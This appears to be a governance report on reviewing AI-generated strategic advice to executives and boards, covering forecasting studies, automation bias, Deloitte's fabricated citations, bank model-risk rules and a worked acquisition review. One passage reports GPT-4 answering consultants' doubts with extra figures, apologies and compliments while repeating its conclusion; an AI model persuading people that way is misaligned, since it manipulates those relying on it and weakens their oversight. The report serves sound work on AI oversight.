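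The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final result, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Gemini placed about 79% of pairs in the right order, against about 60% for the best human forecaster. When the researchers combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the score fell to 0.67. They call this the augmentation trap, because adding a weaker ranking makes the better one less accurate.

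*AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) quotes Csaszar's summary: "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases." That claim is too broad, because the researchers combined finished rankings. Nobody read a model's reasoning and objected to a particular mistake, as a reviewer would.

The managers also did much better at picking the top projects, which is what matters most to an investor. The top five projects in their combined ranking raised 85% as much as the actual top five, close to the leading models' results and far above the best investor's 50%. Kickstarter also suits a model because each project has a standard description and the result arrives quickly, whereas the success of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer runs the business afterwards.

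AI has improved consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* reports a 2023 experiment with more than 750 of the firm's consultants. On a creative product task, around 90% of those using GPT-4 improved, performing 40% better than colleagues without it, and they did best when they left its output unchanged. On a task beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer, according to *The source list*, a catalogue of research on AI. An executive cannot easily tell in advance whether leaving the output unchanged will help or hurt.

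An experiment at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD compared whole boards. In *Aye robot*, Stern describes six boards of human executives and one of chatbots, all with the same agenda. According to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, evaluators rated the AI board significantly higher on decision quality, use of evidence and planning. However, they were rating a discussion of a business case and could not see whether the decision would have worked, so an orderly, well-written discussion would score well even if its conclusion was wrong.

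People probably add most when they know something the documents leave out. Institute of Directors New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote* gives the example of an AI that treated a €600 million reserve as money to optimise. The board kept the reserve because it allowed the family behind the business to refuse a takeover or get through a bad year. This is only an anecdote, but no check of the AI's arithmetic would have found the problem.

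### Why faults get through

Good prose makes advice seem better founded than it is. When a junior analyst understands a market badly, the writing often has gaps in the argument or vague figures. A language model writes equally well with or without the facts, so an executive who spots weak analysis by its style loses a useful signal. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that older automated systems did not supply a fluent explanation with each piece of advice.

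Asking the AI for its reasons may not help. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. If the AI cites clause 14 of a contract, a director can check its reasoning by reading the clause. If it writes a page about changing consumer tastes, the director has more claims to agree with but no source to check them against.

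Arguing with the AI also has problems. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that 72 BCG consultants challenged GPT-4's recommendation about which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number as 244, perhaps counting everyone who took part.) When the consultants expressed doubts, GPT-4 gave more figures to support its original answer. If they persisted, it apologized and complimented them but repeated the same conclusion.

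A model can flatter the person and still defend its answer, so this behavior doesn't rule out sycophancy. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may back down more easily, even when they are right. Either way, a reviewer will learn more from the original document than from challenging the model.

Directors also have little time. Nanyang Business School's *What if AI sits on the board of directors?* (2026) notes that boards typically meet only seven or eight times a year. Time pressure may affect the size of people's errors more than how often they give in to faulty advice. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct answers equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

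Rank may be a greater obstacle in a company than in any of these experiments. Once the chief executive has adopted the AI's plan, anyone who criticises it is criticising the chief executive. Maria Park's written warning did not stop Krafton's chief executive. In the Nanyang interview, the governance scholar Angie Low suspects that if one director opposes a proposal and the boardroom AI's advice supports management, the other directors will increasingly trust the AI. Nobody appears to have tested either effect in an experiment with real directors.

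### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the government accepted and paid for it.

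On 22 August a journalist told Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that a welfare academic had found a significant number of errors in the report, according to letters the department later released. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she had confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist. It gave the wrong title for a real article on social security and used that article to support a point about modular software design. Five days later the department received another query, about the report's citations of court cases.

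On 2 September Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance, saying that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse computer code. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that nobody had told her department that AI had caused the errors. She also noted Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte refunded it.

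Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a new review. Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary but did not change any findings or recommendations. In an apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its people had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

The case is good evidence that both an adviser and a client can miss invented sources. It is weaker evidence that they can miss bad recommendations, because nobody has shown that the findings were wrong, although the assurance that they were right came from Deloitte itself.

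The department had a particular reason to be less careful, since it was paying for an independent review and probably did not expect to have to check the work itself. The person who found the errors worked for neither the department nor the reviewer, and knew the literature well enough to notice that the titles were unfamiliar.

A client without such an expert can open a random sample of the references. If one reference in 20 is false, a sample of ten will include at least one false reference about 40% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 92% of the time. The check takes a junior employee a day at most. It will not catch omissions, and it will catch a real source that the adviser has misunderstood only if the employee also reads the cited passages.

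### When a reviewer makes things worse

Some critics think that human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Officials can then adopt a faulty system more easily, because they can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

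Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can protect a machine and its makers by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the blame fell on pilots who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

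In a company, the person most at risk is a risk officer or analyst who has two hours to sign off the chief executive's AI-assisted plan. The argument applies less to the chief executive, who chose to use the AI and could have rejected its advice.

A weak review can increase the danger. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of an assistant's recommendations are faulty. An independent reviewer who works from the original documents misses 20% of the faults, so 2% of all recommendations are faulty and get through (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). A reviewer who reads the assistant's own summary and trusts the same sources misses 70% of the faults, so 7% get through, though both reviewers can honestly mark the paper "reviewed".

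Now suppose that the directors, if they had no reviewer, would read the papers closely and catch half the faults themselves.

| Who checks | Faulty recommendations that get through |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% |
| Directors only | 5% |
| Weak reviewer, and directors still check | 3.5% |
| Weak reviewer, and directors stop checking | 7% |
| Independent reviewer, and directors stop checking | 2% |

If the directors stop reading closely because the weak reviewer has signed off, the company's figure rises from 5% to 7%, which is worse than having no reviewer. The 3.5% assumes that the directors catch different faults from the reviewer. If both rely on the assistant's summary, they will miss many of the same faults. For the same reason, adding another weak reviewer who relies on that summary might leave the figure close to 7%.

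In defense of human oversight, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated decision systems have many roles besides correcting errors, and that lawmakers should specify which one they want. A company may need someone to explain a plant closure to the workers and answer for it, even if that person does not make the decision more accurate. This is a good reason to have a decision owner, but it does not help a company that is counting on that person to find mistakes.

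Another reply is that people who expect to answer for a mistake take more care. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues partly support this, since even a 10-cent penalty reduced reliance on the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. But accountability can improve a review only if the reviewer has the time and information to do it. Otherwise the reviewer may just write more cautiously without checking the advice any better.

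Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends. Companies could apply the same rule to strategic advice. A review would then count as protection only if the company had tested the review and the reviewer could get a recommendation changed, which banks call effective challenge.

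### Writing down a judgement first

The easiest improvement is to have directors and executives record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance. But it falls far short of eliminating it. The executives in the Nvidia experiment had all written down a forecast before they consulted ChatGPT, and the medical experts had also made a first estimate.

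Firm opinions may protect people from faulty AI advice less than they expect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) analysed 60,252 pairs of beliefs that people reported before and after an AI recommendation. People with extreme beliefs hardly changed them when the AI agreed but changed them a lot when it disagreed, while those with intermediate beliefs changed theirs less. This is partly because someone near the end of a scale has more room to move. Still, a director who is nearly certain that a deal is bad may change his mind more when the AI disagrees than a colleague who was unsure.

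The written view is still useful because it shows when a director has changed her mind, so the chair can ask why. She may have learned that the target company loses its main licence in June, which anyone can confirm. If she can say only that the AI's case was persuasive, she has learned nothing new about the target, and the board should reconsider her original objection.

### Discussion and assigned opposition

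The Nvidia result gives some support for discussion with peers. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with human dialogue, but their experiment did not test the two together. Discussion should help most when people bring different information to it. If five directors have all read the same AI summary, they may agree quickly and become more confident without checking anything. A chair could ask two of them to read the original papers instead and to speak first.

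The evidence for assigning someone to argue against a proposal is stronger, although it predates chatbots. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared methods for group decisions in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Groups with a built-in critic produced better recommendations on a business case than groups that simply sought agreement. The agreement-seeking groups were happier with the process, which may be why companies prefer that approach.

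Charlan Nemeth and colleagues later found, in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), that someone who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. If a director already doubts the plan, the chair should therefore make that person the critic. The critic also needs the original documents and several days to read them, because an objection improvised during the meeting is easy to answer.

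### AI as a critic of AI advice

Birchall reports that one chief executive has an AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who campaigns for changes at a company. Diligent's Brian Stafford told Birchall that this spares boards "awkward" arguments. An AI critic also has no career to protect, and it costs so little that it can examine papers no director has time to challenge.

The awkwardness of a colleague's objection may be useful, however, because the chief executive has to answer someone who can ask again and vote against the plan. Nobody has to defend an AI's objection, so the board can read it without answering it. A named director should therefore choose the AI's most serious objections and insist on a reply to each.

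The researchers who studied GPT-4's replies to the BCG consultants recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise other systems' output. Walsh reports no test of this. A critic built on the same model is likely to miss many of the same faults. Models from different suppliers may do better, but the gain could be small. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings of two strong models from different companies, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.77, but the increase was not statistically significant. They averaged the models' predictions, and having one model criticise the other could work better or worse than that.

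An AI critic may also show something like automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether models that look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on the reports of other programs. A critic that receives only the first assistant's summary has the same weakness as the human reviewer who missed 70% of the faults. The critic should receive the source documents and start in a new conversation, with no sign of which option management prefers.

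A company can test an AI or human critic by planting errors in old board papers. For example, it could add one serious error to 20 of 40 papers, such as a debt missing from the accounts or a recommendation that breaches a contract. A critic that had no part in planting the errors then reviews all 40. The sound papers matter as much as the faulty ones, because a critic that objects to every paper will catch all 20 errors without helping anyone decide.

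Suppose a reviewer finds 6 of the 20 errors and so misses 70%. By the Wilson method, the true miss rate could be from about 48% to 85%. This estimate is rough, but it rules out the 20% that the company may have been assuming. The reviewer will probably catch more errors in the test than in ordinary work, because they know that some papers contain faults and are looking for them. To get closer to normal conditions, the company could occasionally include a faulty paper in the reviewer's ordinary work, provided that someone removes it before it reaches the board.

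## Using existing risk and audit functions

Large companies already employ people to look for problems in managers' plans, and the simplest way to review AI advice is to have these people do it. A risk officer can challenge a deal, a compliance officer can object to a plan that would break the law, and an internal auditor can tell the board that a control does not work. They know the business and already have access to its files. A new AI office would need time to earn the same access, and managers might start to treat "the AI part" of a decision as someone else's responsibility.

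Elena Marova, of Moody's banking advisory business, makes a similar argument about banks' statistical models in *One inventory, one lifecycle*. She thinks separate arrangements for AI create blind spots, especially where one system combines AI with older methods, and recommends a single list of models and a single review process with extra checks for AI. Moody's sells risk services to banks, but her point applies well to board papers. A takeover paper may contain an AI-written argument and an ordinary cash-flow forecast, and two teams reviewing them separately could each approve their half without noticing that the halves contradict each other.

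### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version of its Three Lines Model in 2020. In the model, the people who run the business are the first line, specialists such as risk and compliance staff are the second, and internal audit is the third. For instance, when a manufacturer sells on credit, the sales team chooses which customers to pursue, a credit-risk team limits how much each customer may owe, and internal audit checks whether the company enforces those limits.

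The same division works for an AI recommendation.

| Line | People | Their work | What they should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The executive who wants the advice, the decision owner and their staff | Write the request, check the facts against source documents, answer for the decision | Holding the IT department responsible for the advice because it supplied the assistant |
| Second | Risk, compliance and legal staff | Decide how much review the decision needs, test the assistant, analyse major decisions independently, check law and contracts | Rewriting the plan until they feel bound to defend it |
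| Third | Internal audit | Test whether the reviews happen and whether they catch faults | Approving individual decisions that they will later have to audit |

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued for using this model at companies that develop AI. He pointed out that it is often unclear who at such a company is responsible for managing a risk. He said the model could expose gaps between teams, make risk work more effective and help the board oversee management.

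AI advice is likely to fall into this kind of gap. The IT department checks that an assistant is secure, the lawyers check the supplier's contract, and both may assume that someone else has checked the quality of the advice. But Schuett reasoned from practice in other industries. Schuett did not measure whether companies with three lines have fewer failures, and many banks had all three before the 2008 financial crisis.

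The model also has a serious weakness when the advice is for executives, because its first two lines both belong to management. A chief risk officer may have to challenge the person who sets her pay.

### Model risk management

Banks have the most developed method for reviewing the output of models. If a bank's statistical model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank will lend too much to thousands of people before anyone notices. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes how, before 2008, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments could lose value together, and too few people challenged those models.

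American regulators issued guidance on managing model risk in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

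A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand the risks of each. It then judges each model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, and a bank can sometimes measure it by the value of the loans involved. Models whose purpose is to help a bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier.

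Materiality is separate from a model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A simple model can be highly material if the bank bases its largest decisions on it. The bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes, but a material one needs thorough validation, normally before anyone uses it.

Validators first assess a model's conceptual soundness, which means checking that its design, assumptions and data make sense. They might ask why a bank's model of loan defaults assumes that unemployment will stay below 8%. If the design is too hard to examine, they can compare the model with others. In outcomes analysis, they then compare the model's estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. Monitoring continues for as long as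 the bank uses the model, because customers and markets change.

Many banks buy models from suppliers who keep the code and data secret. The same principles apply to these models under SR 26-2, so the bank should learn what it can about the model's design, monitor its results and record any changes made for the bank's own use. The bank should also consider aggregate risk, since several models that share an assumption or data source can fail at once.

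All of this relies on effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get a model changed. In a takeover, for example, a data scientist who has never worked on one may lack the expertise. A finance director whose bonus depends on the deal is not independent, and a junior analyst has no standing.

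Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, notes that the 2011 version based effective challenge on "incentives, competence, and influence". The new version puts less weight on who reports to whom and more on how rigorous the review is. That flexibility probably helps smaller banks, but for advice to a chief executive we would keep the older emphasis, because even a rigorous reviewer may stay quiet if the chief executive is her boss.

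### What the US guidance leaves out

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (including chatbots) and agentic AI on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without the footnote, most strategic advice would fall outside the guidance's definition of a model, which covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A written recommendation to take over a company does not fit that definition. A bank could therefore validate the statistical model behind a revenue forecast without ever examining the chatbot that used the forecast to argue for a takeover.

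The guidance is also unenforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks still have to control the tools that the guidance excludes. The same footnote leaves them to choose suitable controls under their general risk management and governance. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, took the same position at a meeting on 1 May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

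In April the regulators also promised to ask banks and the public about AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a joint request for information "in the near future." The agencies do not appear to have issued it by late November 2026, although this is hard to confirm. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a request that mentions agentic AI, but that request comes from the FDIC alone and concerns examinations of banks' computer systems.

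The OCC then acted alone, introducing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) The OCC advises examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and says that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. This advice supports the case for using existing functions.

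Much of the OCC's framework would suit strategic advice. A human reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system proposes, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. This requirement is very close to effective challenge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

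However, the framework creates no obligations. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) observes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework focuses on everyday business such as lending, payments and customer service. Its list of activities is open-ended but does not mention advice on the bank's own strategy.

One of the OCC's examples could mislead a bank on this point. The OCC suggests that a simple agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That is sensible for most memos, but a tool used to draft a board paper about a merger may influence the bank's largest decision in ten years. A bank that followed the OCC's own principle of looking at the consequences would put that tool in a high-risk category.

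Tolomia (2026) reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners already ask about AI in every routine examination. A Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), lists some of the questions: what limits banks place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down. All of these concern systems that act, and neither report mentions questions about AI advice to a bank's directors.

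British and Canadian regulators define models more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, has applied its statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. SS1/23 also refers to quantitative methods, but it allows outputs in words and does not exclude generative AI. Moody's reads it as covering a wider range of decision-support tools. The regulator expects the board to approve the bank's approach to model risk and a named senior manager to take responsibility for it.

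Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. An AI-written case for a takeover is therefore probably covered by the Canadian guideline and arguably by the British statement, but not by the US guidance. None of these regulators seems to have considered chief executives using chatbots for advice.

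### General AI standards

Companies outside banking can borrow from two general standards. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Mapping means describing what a system is for and whom it could affect before anyone measures its performance. SR 26-2 defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it closely and still overlook harm to people outside the bank, which NIST's framework includes. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) also covers invented facts and people's over-reliance on AI.

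ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, carry out internal audits at planned intervals and have top management review the results. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The certificate covers the management system rather than the quality of any answer, and the organisation chooses the scope. A retailer could obtain one for its customer chatbot and leave out the AI assistant that its executives use.

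### Applying the banks' method to strategy

| Part of model risk management | Equivalent for strategic advice | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List the assistants that executives and directors use, and the major decisions each has informed | Well, except for private chats |
| Materiality | Rate the decision rather than the software, using the tiers described earlier | Well |
| Conceptual soundness | Check the reasoning and sources, and run the reversed-facts test | Partly, because the company cannot inspect the model's design |
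| Outcomes analysis | Compare forecasts within the advice with results | Badly for the decision as a whole |
| Monitoring | Repeat a fixed set of tests after each update | Partly, because some updates arrive unannounced |
| Vendor models | Negotiate notice of changes and the right to test | Partly, because small customers have little bargaining power |
| Aggregate risk | List the decisions that relied on the same model or assumption | Well within one company |
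| Effective challenge | Appoint a reviewer who can hold back a board paper | Well, if the chief executive cannot overrule the reviewer |

Outcomes analysis fails mainly because strategy produces so few results. A bank's loan-default model may make 100,000 similar predictions a year. A company that makes three acquisitions a year on an assistant's advice, and needs four years to judge each one, will have 12 results after about eight years. If eight of those deals succeeded, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 39% to 86%, so the assistant could be poor or excellent. The supplier will also have replaced the model many times by then.

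Acquisitions also differ, so success with a warehouse business is weak evidence of how the assistant would do with a software company. The company could test the assistant on famous past deals, but their outcomes may already be in the model's training data. Allen and McDonald had to disguise their battery case for this reason.

A partial substitute is to break the advice into claims that can be checked sooner. A recommendation to buy a company might include forecasts of next quarter's sales, the cost of merging two computer systems and the number of engineers who will resign. The buyer could check perhaps 20 such forecasts within a year. This tests whether the assistant's forecasts are reliable, but a plan can be foolish even if all its forecasts are accurate.

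Changes by the supplier are easier to deal with. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with updates and prompts. Some suppliers let business customers keep a dated version of a model for months, so a company can use one version throughout a major decision and test the next before switching. Banks may have to insist on such terms themselves, because US regulators are proposing looser guidance on banks' suppliers in general, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*.

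### An acquisition from prompt to board paper

A hypothetical listed company maintains lifts in offices and hospitals. Its chief executive wants to buy a smaller rival whose owners are asking £170 million. The company would have to borrow the whole price, and a bad deal could bankrupt it, so the decision belongs in the highest tier.

| Step | Reviewer | Test | Added to the decision record | Power to stop |
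|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Risk officer and company lawyer | Does the question allow the answer "do not buy"? May the company share these documents with an AI supplier? | Aim, obligations, personal interests, full request | Either can withhold the documents |
| AI's answer | Finance analyst and operations manager | Does every figure have a reliable source? Do repeated runs agree? | All the answers, the model's version, sources and errors found | Finance director can reject the advice |
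| Independent analysis | Risk analyst who has not seen the AI's answer | What is the target worth, working from original documents? | Dated conclusion, differences from the AI's answer | Chief risk officer can hold back the board paper |
| Board paper | Company secretary | Does the paper match the record, including the objections? | Each draft, and a note of what AI contributed | Board chair can keep it off the agenda |
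| Decision | Directors, including one with no stake in the deal | Has someone answered each objection? | Directors' first views, the vote, reasons and conditions | The board, or the director who must give the second approval |

The head of strategy drafts the request, which mentions that the chief executive is keen on the deal and asks only how much to pay. The risk officer removes the mention of the chief executive's preference and adds two alternatives, opening new depots and doing nothing. She also records that the chief executive's bonus depends on revenue growth. The lawyer finds that the confidentiality agreement with the sellers forbids the company to put their financial accounts into a public chatbot but allows it to use its secure business chatbot account.

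The assistant receives the target's accounts and sales brochure and recommends paying up to £180 million. The target earns £12 million a year, it explains, and merging depots would save another £6 million. Similar firms sell for about ten times their annual profit:

(12 + 6) × 10 = £180 million

The finance analyst finds the £12 million in the accounts, but the £6 million saving comes from the sellers' brochure. The operations manager checks the depots on a map and finds that half have to stay open, because the contracts require an engineer to reach a trapped passenger within an hour. The saving is therefore £3 million, and the target is worth £150 million.

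Meanwhile the risk analyst asks the sellers for their largest contracts, which nobody had given to the assistant. One hospital group provides £4 million of the annual profit and can cancel if the business changes hands. If it does, the value falls again:

(12 − 4 + 3) × 10 = £110 million

The head of strategy then has the assistant draft the board paper. The draft opens with the £180 million figure and mentions the hospital contract on page 38. The company secretary compares the draft with the record and sends it back. The new version opens with all three valuations and includes a page the risk analyst wrote herself.

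The directors write down their views before the meeting and then agree to offer £110 million upfront, plus £40 million if the hospital group is still a customer after two years. The later payment is an earnout, like Krafton's, so the board also decides who may change the service to the hospitals before the payment is due. The sellers refuse and find another buyer at £165 million.

The company may never find out whether it was right to let the deal go. If the hospital group stays with the new owner, the chief executive will say that the review lost the company a good acquisition. The board can answer only that its decision was reasonable on the facts it had, and it needs a good record to show this.

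### The decision record

The decision record lets someone who was not involved reconstruct how the advice became a decision. The OCC's framework contains a similar idea for AI agents: National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* refers to records sufficient to reconstruct their significant actions. For a major decision the record can be two or three pages with attachments. It should contain:

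- the decision, its tier and the decision owner
- the aim, the obligations and any personal interests, written before anyone asked the AI
- the complete conversations, including rephrased questions and discarded answers
- the name and version of the model, its instructions and the documents it received
- each reviewer's name, the time spent and the conclusion, with the date
- every objection, the reply to it and the name of anyone who overruled it
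- the final decision, with reasons, dissent and stopping conditions
- the forecasts that the company will check later, and when

The dates show whether the independent analyst reached a conclusion before seeing the AI's. The time spent matters too, because an approval means very little if the reviewer spent 15 minutes on a 200-page proposal. Similarly, Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says that banks' records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective.

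The company secretary should keep the record in a system that the person who asked for the advice cannot edit. Lawyers may later read the record in court, which gives executives a reason to write less down. Recording everything may also drive people back to private chatbots. It seems better to keep full records only for serious and potentially catastrophic decisions, and a line or two for the rest.

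### When the chief executive wants the advice

The lift company's chief risk officer could hold back the paper because the board had given her that power. In many companies she would have had to persuade the chief executive, who wanted the deal. At Krafton, Maria Park could only try to persuade her chief executive.

The fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom shows why it matters that auditors can report problems without going through executives. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the fraud, although the *American Banker* article lists internal audit there among controls that existed on paper but were not designed to challenge anyone. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who led the auditors, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief and her superior, asked her to postpone the audit, but she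 could go to the chair of the audit committee, and did. The board dismissed Sullivan that June.

WorldCom went bankrupt the following month, so the auditors found the fraud too late to save it. To stop a ruinous plan, a company needs a similar route before it makes the decision. The chair of the audit committee should choose the reviewer whenever the chief executive has asked for the AI's advice or stands to gain from it. The committee's approval should also be required to dismiss the chief risk officer or cut her pay.

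The most useful rule is that a reviewer's refusal stands until the committee overturns it. At Krafton, this rule would have required Kim to convince the committee before continuing, rather than leaving Park to convince him to stop. The rule will not help if the committee always defers to the chief executive. It can also delay an urgent decision by a day or two, so the committee needs a deputy who can answer at short notice.

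### Internal audit of AI advice

There is some precedent for auditors questioning strategy. The consulting firm Protiviti (2017) listed internal audit's role in challenging management's strategic decisions among the subjects of the OCC's guidance for bank auditors. SR 26-2 describes a narrower role, in which internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective, and leaves validation to others. The narrower role suits AI advice better, because an auditor who helped to approve the lift deal could not later judge the review impartially.

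An annual audit could begin by looking for AI-assisted decisions that never reached a reviewer. The auditors choose 20 major decisions from the board's minutes, ask each decision owner whether AI contributed, and check the answers against the logs of the company's AI accounts. They can then repeat a few of the independent analyses and interview reviewers privately about pressure from executives. The planted-error test described earlier also belongs in the audit, because the auditors had no part in the original reviews.

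Auditors should also check how often reviewers object. Suppose a risk team has approved 60 AI recommendations in a row, and earlier tests suggest that about one in ten contains a serious fault. The chance that all 60 were sound is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. The team has almost certainly missed something, unless executives withdrew the faulty recommendations before the team saw them.

Schuett's second paper on the subject, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), argues that internal auditors could find ineffective risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Such a contact would have been useful to Thiago Oliveira at Krafton, who shared his suspicions only with a colleague. Schuett was writing about companies whose models might develop dangerous abilities, but an employee who sees a chief executive misuse AI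 advice also needs someone safe to tell.

Most companies don't have enough of this work to justify a new department. If a company makes 12 major decisions a year and each needs five days of independent analysis, that is 60 working days, just over a quarter of one person's year. Skills are a bigger problem. A good risk analyst can value a lift company, but few risk or audit teams have anyone who can design a reversed-facts test or tell whether an update has changed a model's behaviour. The company will have to train someone or hire one specialist, who can work inside the risk function. Smaller companies often have no risk function or internal audit. They could ask a director with no part in the plan to read the source documents, and pay an outside specialist to test the assistant.

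## A senior officer, a board committee or an outside auditor

Some writers on corporate governance want someone more senior than a risk analyst to oversee a company's AI, because even a well-trained analyst can lose an argument with a chief executive. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) proposed an AI review board with members from inside and outside the company. A member of the executive committee, ideally the chief risk officer, would chair the review board and sign off every AI project, and the review board could veto any project.

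The proposal covers AI projects of every kind, but its main example concerns strategy. An American drugstore chain used AI to predict which neighbourhoods would be profitable and to recommend where to open or close stores. In areas with large minority and low-income populations, the AI consistently recommended closures and no openings. Top managers stepped in and accepted some losses to avoid reducing access to medicines there.

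This is a good example of advice that serves the wrong aim, but it is a weak argument for a new body, because the executives noticed the problem and rejected the advice themselves. A review board would be more useful when executives like what the AI recommends, as Krafton's chief executive did. Candelon and his co-authors, two of whom worked for the consulting firm BCG, report no results from companies that tried their design.

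ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, says in *Five Signs Your Organization Is Underestimating AI Risk at Senior Levels* that AI is exposing companies where nobody clearly owns the risk and where governance exists mainly in theory. The law firm A&O Shearman says in *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) that companies may need new management committees or new routes for raising concerns.

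Nobody seems to have published a full design for a post that oversees AI advice to executives in particular. If a more general oversight post were adapted for this, its holder would keep the list of major decisions that AI has influenced, make sure each gets the review its tier requires, have the assistants tested after updates, and tell the board what the reviews found. The holder would not choose the strategy.

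### The powers the post needs

Whoever holds this role has to be able to see where AI shaped a decision. ISACA's *AI Answers Are Becoming Business Decisions* says an AI system is not ready for sensitive use unless it can show who asked the question, what data it used, which controls applied and why it gave its answer. A company can log the first three, but it cannot rely on a model's own account of why it gave an answer. Requiring every major board paper to state whether AI contributed and where the conversation is stored would be simpler and would help more. An executive could still lie about a private chat, but would have to make the false statement to the board in writing.

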